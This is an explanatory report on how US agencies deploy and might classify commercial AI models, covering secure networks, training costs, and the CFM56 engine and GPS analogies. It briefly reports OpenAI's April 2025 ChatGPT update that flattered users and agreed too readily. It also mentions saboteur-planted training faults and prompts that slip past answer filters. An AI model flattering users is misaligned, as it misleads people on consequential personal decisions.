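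Scientists at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. OpenAI says there are about 15,000 scientists across all the national laboratories, so Venado probably has thousands of potential users at most. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that people had become dependent on the model surprisingly fast. Los Alamos reported in late 2026 that use had increased.

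Vox reports that the move to the secure network also cut off several scientific projects, which is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. One is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with Nvidia chips, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which oversees the weapons laboratories. A laboratory that wants to use AI for both secret and open research may therefore have to pay for two sets of machines.

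Public accounts of the transfer do not explain how updates arrive. Venado has no internet connection, so someone has to carry in each new version or send it over a link that passes data only inward. Staff then have to check and install it, so OpenAI cannot correct a fault overnight as it can in ChatGPT. Venado was already behind what the public could use on August 28, when the laboratory announced that it was running OpenAI's "latest o3 reasoning model". OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier.

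### Classified clouds

Agencies without a suitable supercomputer can rent computing power from commercial providers, which build separate clouds for classified work. Amazon opened one for Top Secret data in 2014 and another for Secret data in 2017. In May 2024, Microsoft placed GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud with no internet connection.

On June 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced that a cloud built with Amazon was the first to receive enterprise authorization for Secret/Restricted Data, which is nuclear weapons information at the Secret level. The cloud connects nuclear weapons laboratories and factories across the country and will run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. NNSA could install a model once for many sites, but a break-in might also expose the work of more than one laboratory.

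### Models adapted for government

Some agencies want a model that behaves differently from the public version. A refusal that prevents misuse by the public could stop a weapons engineer from doing ordinary work. Anthropic introduced Claude Gov for national security customers in June 2025 and said these models refused less often when given classified material. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to military records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

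A company can reduce refusals by changing the filters around a model, which leaves the weights unchanged, or by training the model further. Further training changes the weights, but most of the model's abilities still come from the commercial version. A thief who stole the commercial weights would therefore have most of what the government has. The government's version might still be a more attractive target because it refuses fewer requests.

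### The Pentagon's agreements and the delays

The Pentagon has bought AI from several companies at once. In July 2025, it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop uses of AI for national security (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements covering classified systems with seven companies (Associated Press, *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, 2026), including Google, Nvidia and SpaceX (Setty, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*, 2026).

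Government users often get a model later than the public. The table gives three cases with known dates.

| Model and where it runs | Classification | Public release | Government use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Microsoft's isolated cloud | Top Secret | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o3 on Venado | Classified, level not published | April 2025 | Delivered in May 2025, on a classified network by late August | 1 month to delivery, about 4 to classified use |
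| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT Enterprise | Unclassified | July 2026 | August 2026 | 26 days |

Kelley (2026) reported the last case in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. That case was quick partly because the service already had approval under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud products. OpenAI could add a new model to a service that officials had already examined.

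New services can take much longer, even for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that a custom ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for 3 million military and civilian staff. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added it on August 31, nearly seven months later, after months of security testing.

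The government's version may also do less. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, connect other software to it or use it in an email inbox. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a model's release date doesn't fully measure the delay.

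A foreign intelligence officer with an ordinary ChatGPT account may have a newer and more convenient model than an American analyst on a classified network. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, tells agencies to buy faster for this reason. Agencies could speed up the paperwork, but someone would still have to move each version onto the classified network and test it.

### What the classified network protects

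The secret part of this arrangement is what the government sends to the model. An analyst's question can reveal which country an agency is watching, and an attached report can reveal how the agency got its information. On an isolated network, both stay hidden from foreign spies and from the company that made the model. Moonshot's customers lacked this protection when Moonshot passed their requests to Anthropic.

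The weights get much less protection. The same or nearly the same file also runs in the ordinary data centers that serve the public, and a thief will choose the easiest copy to steal. Suppose a model runs at 20 commercial sites, each with a 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and at one classified site with a 0.1% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets the weights from at least one site that year is 18.3%. Making the classified site perfectly safe would reduce it only to 18.2%.

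The armed guards at Los Alamos protected OpenAI's property on the road and made it harder for anyone to swap the disks for a version with hidden faults. An isolated copy can also keep running if an attack cuts off the internet or the company's own service fails. But neither guards nor isolation can remove a fault that was in the model before OpenAI copied it, such as one a saboteur might have introduced during training.

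The model's abilities are no secret either, unless the government's version has learned something that the public one has not.

### Training on classified data

A model can process a classified document without retaining it. The system loads the document and the user's question into the chips' memory, the model computes an answer, and the system can then delete both. The model's weights stay the same, so the next user cannot get the document out of them.

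In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The goal is to make the models more accurate at military tasks. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and officials would first test the idea on unclassified data.

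A model trained on classified data may be able to reproduce a passage from a surveillance report or state a fact inferred from several reports. Anyone who stole the weights could query the model as much as they liked, so the weights would have to be kept secret, regardless of how the commercial version was handled.

Such weights would also be much easier to classify than purely commercial ones, because the government would own the data and presumably pay for the training under a contract. If the documents contained nuclear weapons data, the born-secret rule might apply too. Los Alamos already uses records from more than 1,000 nuclear tests to train AI, according to Vox, though not necessarily OpenAI's models.

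Need-to-know rules are harder to enforce inside a trained model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a different approach. Its chatbot Terrier, which runs on the lab's classified network, finds relevant documents among more than two million and answers from them. The developers had to make sure that users could reach only the files that their clearance and work allowed. Staff can add or withdraw a document without retraining.

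A model trained on all two million documents would have no such boundary between files. The laboratory could limit the model to people allowed to see everything, or train a separate one for each group of users. It could also filter the answers, but a clever question might get past the filter. Searching seems better when analysts mainly need facts from particular documents, while training is more useful when the model needs a skill, such as recognizing equipment in an unusual kind of radar image.

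Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have built a prototype that trains a shared model without pooling their data, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing*. In this technique, called federated learning, each laboratory trains the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. This protects the original files, but the finished model is trained on all three collections, so its weights may need as much protection as the most sensitive collection.

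A company could not put weights trained on classified data back into its public service, and distilling them into a commercial model would also risk disclosing that data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* notes that the military versions would be separate from the public ones. The Pentagon could adopt a better commercial model, but the public would gain little from what the military version had learned.

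The two versions would also diverge over time. When the company released a stronger model, the Pentagon would have to repeat the secret training on it or keep using the old one. The Pentagon could reduce this work by training only an adapter, a much smaller set of extra weights that runs alongside the unchanged commercial weights. The adapter would hold most of what was secret. But an adapter normally works only with the model it was trained on, so each new commercial model would still need a new adapter.

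### When the supplier has other customers

A company that sells mainly to the public can refuse the government's terms and stay in business. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out certain uses of its models connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". When talks broke down in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, and Anthropic went to court. Vincent reported that the case was still going on in September.

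The Pentagon could stop using Anthropic's models because other companies sold comparable ones. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the change had gone very well, and that users of Maven, a military data system made by Palantir, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. The Pentagon had an interest in presenting the move as a success. Still, moving most of its classified work within months would have been far harder if only one company had made such a model.

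The break also affected companies outside the dispute. Anthropic's models were built into other suppliers' systems, and the Pentagon had to move its Maven work to other models. A commercial developer therefore has to consider how a dispute with the government might affect customers that sell to the military.

Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading company can change from month to month. The Pentagon benefits from this competition without paying for all of it, since the companies also develop their models for the public. If the Pentagon made one company's best model secret and took it off the market, it would have fewer alternatives in the next dispute, and the company would have no other customers for that model.

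## Who would pay for training if the model could not be sold

Customers and investors pay for almost all the training behind the models the Pentagon uses. If the government classified a model and took it off the market, someone would have to replace that money. The US government could afford one leading company's research at its present size, but the cost has been growing so fast that it may not be able to for long. The government would also have to deal with the enormous orders for computing that the company placed in expectation of future sales.

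### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes Anthropic had issued that can convert into shares.

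OpenAI is further from covering its costs. It told investors that its third-quarter revenue had risen to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) put its operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

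The two revenue figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts everything that cloud companies' customers pay for its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these channels, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Businesses and consumers each supply about half of OpenAI's revenue, according to the same report, but Anthropic depends much more on businesses. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that pay by usage, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

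Neither breakdown lists government sales separately, but those sales are probably small. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth at most $200 million each, which is about what Anthropic now takes in per day.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing and data centers. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. In November 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman put his company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

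Kahn points out that Anthropic must pay much of this regardless of demand for its models, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A classification order would have the same effect as all of Anthropic's customers leaving at once.

### How sales pay for training

Some of the money from customers pays directly for training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received $16.3 billion from its customers and spent $2.4 billion serving them. The $13.9 billion difference was more than it spent on research and development.

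When an AI company's revenue falls short of its costs, investors cover the losses because they expect later sales. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to the leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic was recently in a similar position. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that it earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Investors who paid for the early models were betting on that change.

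According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. The company planned to sell the public about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). People buying those shares expect the company to have something to sell.

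Suppliers help with the financing too. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic. They rent computing to it and sell its models through their clouds, and those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue. If nobody could buy Claude, these companies would lose a product and perhaps a computing customer, and their shares in Anthropic would fall in value.

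The same expectations support spending on a much larger scale. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That adds up to about $740 billion, or more than 2% of US national output. Not all of it is for AI, and these companies have income from other businesses. Google could use its advertising profits to keep training Gemini for some time without selling it, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable second business.

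### Training costs more than serving

A secret project would save the money that companies spend on computers to answer the public, but at Anthropic this is a minority of the computing bill. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers took $2.4 billion, or about 27%. Most of the rest went to research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The share for serving may well be higher at OpenAI, which answers far more people who pay nothing.

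Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If 73% still went to research, research computing cost about $29 billion a year, which is a rough estimate of the cost of a leading training program.

Researchers' pay and other costs are extra. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion for the first half of the year, but that is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill, so it probably includes salaries. Subtracting research computing from that figure leaves about $3 billion for six months, or $6 billion a year, which brings the whole program to about $35 billion a year.

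The final training run for any one model is a small part of this spending. Most of the money goes on experiments, failed attempts, generating data, and models that never go on sale. A government that wanted only to train one model by known methods could do it for far less, but it would soon fall behind.

### Comparison with intelligence, nuclear weapons, Manhattan and Apollo

The table compares this estimate with US spending on secret programs, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program. The table uses a US output of $32 trillion a year. The Congressional Research Service calculated in 2009 that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of national output in their most expensive year. That share would be about $130 billion today.

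| Program | Billions of dollars a year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, at the third-quarter rate | 68 | 0.21% |
| Anthropic's research program, estimated | 35 | 0.11% |
| The same program at half the cost | 17.5 | 0.05% |
| The same program at double the cost | 70 | 0.22% |
| US intelligence, requested for fiscal year 2026 | about 115 | 0.36% |
| Nuclear warheads and the sites that make them | about 20 | 0.06% |
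| All US nuclear forces, average for 2025 to 2034 | about 95 | 0.30% |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year, at today's output | about 130 | 0.4% |

The figure for all nuclear forces comes from the Congressional Budget Office and includes missiles, submarines and bombers.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI's costs ran at an annual rate of about $84 billion in the third quarter, and if most of that was research, a leading program costs more than the table assumes. A merged national project might also be bigger than any one company's program. But it could save money by not repeating experiments that several companies now run separately.

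The United States could afford the program even at double the cost, since it would still take a smaller share of output than the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peak. But Congress would almost certainly have to find new money, because even half the cost would be about 15% of the intelligence budget.

Other conclusions depend on the estimated cost of the research. At $35 billion, the research costs more than the warhead program, but at half that it costs slightly less. Anthropic's present revenue could pay for the research at $35 billion, but not at $70 billion.

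How fast costs grow matters more than any of this. Josh You finds that Anthropic's computing costs have been quadrupling every year, and OpenAI's tripling. If a secret project's costs quadrupled each year from $35 billion, they would pass the Manhattan and Apollo peak in about 11 months. Starting at half that amount would delay this by only six months. No government program has kept up such growth for long in peacetime, and companies may not either. But a secret project that grew more slowly than its foreign rivals could lose its lead, even with a large first budget.

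### If the government paid

The government could therefore pay for the research for at least a year or so, but paying every year would be harder. An agency must usually persuade Congress again each year, while Anthropic can seek some $60 billion in a single sale of shares. Multiyear contracts like those the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended would help, but a contract based on today's costs might cover only part of next year's costs.

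The government would also have to decide what happens to Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments. The payments due in the next 12 months are twice the estimated cost of the research, because Anthropic has ordered computing for the customers it expects as well as for training. The government could take over the contracts or leave Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers with the losses. Other companies would probably take much of the unwanted capacity because demand for chips is strong, but far fewer would want it if the government had taken every leading model off the market.

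Paying staff would also be a problem. OpenAI's $2.6 billion of pay in shares comes to more than $10 billion a year, and those shares are valuable only because investors expect large sales. A secret project would have to replace them with cash, at rates far above government salaries, or appeal to patriotism. That appeal was much easier during the Manhattan Project because the country was at war.

Classifying only one company's model would cost less than a national project, but it might frighten investors in the other companies. They already know from the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 that officials can stop sales within hours. Anthropic's revenue still grew 144% in the quarter in which most of that interruption fell, so investors could treat it as a brief accident. They would find a permanent ban harder to dismiss, and the government might then have to support several companies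 instead of one.

### If the model were worth more inside the company

A company might not need to sell a model if its own use of the model became valuable enough. Anthropic's plans partly depend on this. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the business plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

A company that stopped selling its model could use it to improve its own research, but that would not cover its current computing bills. It would need to sell something the model had made, such as a drug, a chip design or finished software. These products might reveal what the model can do, and some take years to bring in money.

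Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Without revenue, that would cover its expenses for about two years at its third-quarter rate, or for a little over one year if its computing costs kept quadrupling. Lenders might withdraw the credit before then. OpenAI could not last as long without revenue, because it already loses more than $10 billion a quarter with more than 100 million paying users.

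This reply is strongest for a company that expects its internal model to transform research within a year or two. Such a company could withhold the model and try to operate on its cash reserves. If the breakthrough came late, it would have to return to the market or ask the government for help.

### If the public got a weaker version

A split release would keep some of the revenue, but Anthropic's customers move quickly to new models. According to Lorica, models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic had sold only its older models, and customers had bought no more of them than they did, it would have kept less than a fifth of that quarter's revenue.

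That is too pessimistic, because the customers left the older models for better ones from the same company. If Anthropic had not offered the new models, many customers would have stayed with the old ones, especially if competitors also had to hold theirs back. The outcome depends heavily on when rivals offer something equal, as it did in the earlier model of release delays.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic brings in $68 billion of revenue a year and spends about $11 billion on serving customers. If serving costs fell in line with sales, it would have to keep about 60% of that revenue to pay for $35 billion of research, ignoring what it spends on sales and administration. It would need about 30% if research cost half as much. If research cost twice as much, even its full revenue would not be enough, and investors would have to make up the difference, as they do for OpenAI.

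A delay would probably hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI. Software companies pay Anthropic for long and difficult work, where a better model saves them hours, and they can switch suppliers easily. Half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, many of whom ask simple questions and might not notice they were using last spring's model. OpenAI also sells advertising, and said in August that this was bringing in $1 billion a year.

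Prices are also under pressure. Discounts and price cuts on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. A company whose older model had to compete with newer foreign ones, some of them free to download, would have to cut its prices further.

Some of the lost revenue would have come from customers that a secrecy policy is meant to exclude. Lorica found that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers the company later caught breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. At the third-quarter rate, that is $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Not all of these customers were copying the model, but stricter screening would reduce revenue even without classification.

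### What users contribute besides money

Public use shows developers what a model is good for. Lorica reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Most had started small, and some of the growth presumably came from uses they had discovered themselves. A secret project would depend on its own staff and a few agencies to think of these uses.

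Users also supply feedback when they rate answers, correct mistakes, rephrase questions the model misunderstood, and abandon tasks it handles badly. Developers can train the next model on some of this, though they usually promise business customers not to train on their data. Public feedback matters less than it used to for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is still hard to replace for advice, writing and other work that people judge differently.

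A large audience is especially useful for finding rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations would appear 50 times a day if 500 million people each had one conversation a day. If the only users were the 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories, each having 20 conversations a day, it would appear about once a month, and the person who saw it might not recognize it as a fault.

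An episode at OpenAI shows both the value and the dangers of user feedback. In April 2025 the company updated the model behind ChatGPT, which then flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made more use of people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have encouraged the flattery. The company's standard tests missed the problem, but users noticed it almost at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days.

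Cleared staff could also have reported the flattery, but they are a narrower group than the public. Scientists at a weapons laboratory are unlikely to ask a model whether to leave their spouse or stop taking their medication, and flattery does the most harm on questions like these.

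## Sealed jet engine cores and the degraded GPS signal

In 1973 the US government agreed to let a French company help build and sell a jet engine without seeing inside its most sensitive part. From 1990 to 2000 it let anyone use the Global Positioning System (GPS), a military navigation system, but deliberately added an error to the public signal. Under both policies, the public could use the technology while the government restricted part of it.

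### A bomber's engine core in an airliner

In April 1970, executives of Snecma, a state-owned French engine maker now called Safran Aircraft Engines, suggested to General Electric (GE) that the two companies build an airliner engine together. Snecma had a design study called the M56, according to *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, a history written for GE (Kennedy, 2019). GE was studying a similar engine based on the F101, which it was developing for the US Air Force's B-1 bomber. The joint engine became the CFM56.

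GE planned to contribute the F101's core. CFM International, the joint company that sells the CFM56, describes the core as the compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine. The compressor squeezes incoming air, and the combustor burns fuel in it. The hot gas then spins the high-pressure turbine, which drives the compressor. The gas leaving the core still has enough energy to spin another turbine, which turns the large fan at the front of the engine. In an airliner, the fan produces most of the thrust.

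The core was sensitive partly because it could power many kinds of aircraft. Engineers can put a different fan and exhaust around the same core to make an engine for a bomber, a fighter or an airliner. GE later built the F110, an engine for F-16 fighters, around the F101's core.

The core was also very hard to make. In an advanced engine, the gas that enters the turbine can be hotter than the melting point of the turbine's metal blades. The blades survive because the manufacturer casts them from special nickel alloys and runs cooler air through tiny channels inside them. A rival with a finished blade can measure its shape and analyze its metal, but won't know exactly how the manufacturer cast it or kept flaws out of thousands of others. According to an appendix to a 1991 National Academies report, the critical technology of commercial jet engines was in design, materials and manufacturing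 processes, not in the finished products. The report's panel did not count the appendix among its own findings.

### The refusal of 1972 and the settlement of 1973

GE applied for a license to export the core in 1972. The State Department office that handled arms exports recommended refusal because the core was part of a strategic weapon, the Defense Department had paid for it, and Americans might lose jobs because of the deal. Kennedy adds that the treasury secretary, George Shultz, objected that a foreign government would get the technology years before the F101 entered service on the B-1. By August, Aviation Week (1972) had reported that the decision had reached the presidents of both countries. The administration refused the license in a memorandum of September 19, which the Nixon Library lists as fully declassified.

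GE came back in early 1973 with a compromise, which Peter Flanigan, President Nixon's assistant for international economic affairs, described in a since-declassified memo (Flanigan, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)*). The core would go to France in late 1974 instead of 1973, GE would take charge of assembling the engine, and the most sensitive tests would take place in the United States. Flanigan thought this reduced many of the security risks but did not eliminate them. The Defense Department wanted better physical safeguards and a formal agreement with the French government.

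Refusing again would also have had drawbacks. The new engine would take about $350 million to develop, and neither GE nor its main American competitor, Pratt & Whitney, seemed willing to pay for such an engine alone. Flanigan expected American participation to discourage the Europeans from forming their own engine consortium. But he also warned that the deal would strengthen Snecma as a competitor in the long run.

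The government also wanted some of its money back. It had spent about $100 million on the parts of the core that the CFM56 would use, and its contract with GE entitled it to recover $45 million to $50 million from foreign commercial sales. GE offered $20,000 per engine, which it expected to total about $80 million on sales of about 4,000 engines. The Defense Department wanted $100 million, half of it in advance. But GE already had a valid contract, and Flanigan told Nixon that the government could not force the company to pay more.

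Nixon had three options. The State Department wanted to grant the license as GE had requested, and the Defense Department wanted to postpone the decision. Flanigan recommended granting it on GE's terms if France agreed to protect the technology, and Nixon chose this option. According to CFM International's timeline, Nixon and French President Georges Pompidou removed the political obstacles when they met in Iceland in May 1973.

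The formal decision followed on June 4 and set two conditions. France had to sign an agreement on physical security and protection of the technology. It also had to promise not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft, a condition unrelated to keeping the core secret.

### The locked room in France

GE built the cores in the United States and shipped them to Snecma's factory in France. There, each core went into a locked room that even Snecma's president could not enter. Snecma supplied the front and rear sections of the engine, and GE employees attached them to the core inside the room. The assembled engine then came out for finishing.

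Snecma could design its sections without seeing inside the core, but it needed to know the size of the connections and the pressure, temperature and flow of the gas that crossed them. *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, a 1976 engineering paper, describes how the two companies defined and controlled these connections and handled security. Because the core had only a few well-defined connections, it was much easier to seal off than a part that Snecma's engineers had to adjust from day to day.

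The first complete engine ran in Ohio in June 1974, and another ran in France that December. Then the companies waited years for a customer. In April 1979, they were two weeks from freezing development when United Airlines decided to put the engine on 30 of its older jets. By June 2018, they had built more than 32,000 engines, about eight times GE's 1973 forecast.

Histories of the engine describe the locked room as an early measure but give no end date for it. The room could not have kept the core from the engine's buyers, because airlines began flying with the CFM56 in 1982 and mechanics have to open an engine's core to inspect and replace worn parts. The division of work lasted much longer, with GE continuing to make the core while Snecma made the fan and the turbine that drives it.

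The US government also kept control of the knowledge needed to make a core. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-50* (1996) dealt specifically with exports of "hot-section" technology, meaning the combustor and turbine. By then, thousands of complete CFM56 engines were flying around the world.

### What is known about leaks

Kennedy reports no leak to France, though GE would have little reason to publicize one. GE and Snecma engineers also worked together for decades, and Snecma's staff may have learned a good deal that left no record.

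The stronger suspicions concern China. US congressional investigators reported in 1999 that China had legally bought two CFM56 engines in the early 1980s, supposedly to study an upgrade for civilian aircraft. China later said a fire had destroyed them. The investigators thought it more likely that Chinese engineers had broken the conditions of the sale and copied parts of the engines for combat aircraft.

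Chinese engineers soon had many more examples within reach. GE's *A 20-Year Success Story* (2005) says that Chinese airlines received their first CFM56-powered Boeing 737s in 1985 and were operating more than 1,075 of the engines 20 years later. Some manufacturing knowledge probably also spread through ordinary business. According to GE Aerospace, GE and Snecma bought more than $500 million of engine parts from Chinese manufacturers in 2014, including parts for the CFM56.

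Defense analysts believe China drew on the CFM56 for its WS-10 fighter engine, which it reportedly began developing in 1986. If so, having the engine did not let China copy it quickly. In 2009 the head of China's state aircraft company called the WS-10's quality unsatisfactory. Reports the next year said the engine lasted only 30 hours, while the Russian engine it was meant to replace ran for 400 hours before needing refurbishment. *Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011) found that China's two most modern fighters in production still relied on Russian engines, and put its military aircraft industry 15 to 20 years behind the leaders. Other analysts said that year that Chinese factories were especially weak at making turbine blades and keeping their processes consistent.

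The WS-10 became dependable enough for some twin-engine fighters after 2009, and by 2020 China had put it in the J-10C, which has no second engine to fall back on if the first fails. The 34 years from the reported start of the project to the J-10C suggest that China's main difficulty was learning to make the parts, and that having a complete engine could help only a little with that. They don't show how long it takes to copy a core, because the WS-10 is a different engine and China's aircraft industry had other problems.

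### The public and encrypted GPS signals

GPS satellites carry accurate clocks and constantly broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Distances from three satellites are enough to find a position, and a fourth lets the receiver correct its own, much cheaper clock. The timing has to be extremely precise because an error of a ten-millionth of a second in a satellite's clock makes the distance wrong by 30 meters.

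To time the signals, a receiver matches them against a known pattern of ones and zeros, called a code. The original satellites broadcast two:

- The coarse/acquisition code was public, so any company could build a receiver that used it.
- The precise code ran ten times faster and came on two radio frequencies, which let a receiver measure and remove the delay that the upper atmosphere adds. From 1994 the military routinely encrypted this code, so only a receiver with the current key could use it fully.

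In early tests, the public GPS code placed receivers within about 20 to 30 meters, which was much better than planners had expected and only somewhat less accurate than the military signal. The Defense Department worried that an enemy could use the public code to aim weapons, so in March 1990 it turned on Selective Availability, which made the timing of the satellites' signals drift slightly and unpredictably. The satellites could also broadcast slightly false positions for themselves. Military receivers had keys that let them remove these errors. The government promised civilians only horizontal accuracy within 100 meters 95% of the time.

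### How civilians cancelled the error

The deliberate error came from the satellites, so it affected all civilian receivers in the same region almost equally. A receiver at a known position could therefore measure the error and send corrections to the others, a method called differential GPS.

Suppose surveyors have determined the exact position of a radio station in a harbor. The station calculates that satellite A is 22,000,000 meters away, but its GPS receiver measures 22,000,045 meters. The signal makes the satellite seem 45 meters too far away, so the station broadcasts an instruction to subtract 45 meters from any measured distance to satellite A.

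A boat 30 kilometers away measures 22,013,047 meters to the same satellite and subtracts the 45-meter correction, which gives 22,013,002. The true distance is 22,013,000 meters, so the correction reduces the boat's error from 47 meters to 2. The station and the boat repeat this for all satellites whose signals both receive.

| Satellite | Error the station measures | Correction it broadcasts | Boat's error before correction | Boat's error after correction |
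|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +45 m | −45 m | +47 m | +2 m |
| B | −30 m | +30 m | −31 m | −1 m |
| C | +12 m | −12 m | +13 m | +1 m |
| D | −62 m | +62 m | −63 m | −1 m |

The boat then calculates its position from the four corrected distances. Small errors remain because the signals reach the boat and the station through slightly different parts of the atmosphere. The deliberate error kept changing, so stations had to send new corrections every few seconds.

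The station needed only an ordinary receiver, a radio transmitter and its independently known position, and a hostile army could have set up the same equipment. The station's operators never broke the encryption or learned how the military generated the error.

Companies sold corrections by FM radio and satellite. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard built its own network of stations along the coasts, which gave ships positions accurate to within 10 meters, and often to within 1 to 3. One part of the government was paying to remove an error that another part was adding. The crew of a fishing boat with a cheap correction receiver could determine their position more accurately than a soldier who used the encrypted signal alone.

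### The Gulf War and the end of the error

The error inconvenienced the US military within months. When American forces gathered in Saudi Arabia in 1990, they had far too few military receivers to find their way across a desert with few landmarks. The Defense Department bought thousands of commercial receivers, and some soldiers asked their families to send one. These receivers used the public signal, so Selective Availability made them less accurate for American troops too. The military turned it off in August 1990 and turned it back on in July 1991, after the war.

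The wartime decision gave Iraq's forces the same accurate signal, but they had far fewer receivers and less to gain from it. American commanders evidently thought the error would harm their own forces more than Iraq's.

In 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it intended to end Selective Availability within ten years. On May 1, 2000, President Clinton ordered the military to turn it off that night. At a measuring station in Kentucky, 95% of positions fell within 45 meters of the true location on May 1 and within 6.3 meters on May 3. (The May 1 error was smaller than the promised 100 meters because the promise also had to cover less favorable places and times.) After the change, a car's navigation system could usually tell which street the car was on without a separate correction service.

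The administration said the military had shown it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without degrading it for everyone else. In 2007 the Defense Department announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add the error.

### The encrypted signals that remain

The military still broadcasts encrypted signals, but accuracy is no longer the main reason for them. Newer satellites broadcast civilian signals on more than one frequency, so a good civilian receiver can correct for atmospheric errors much as a military one does.

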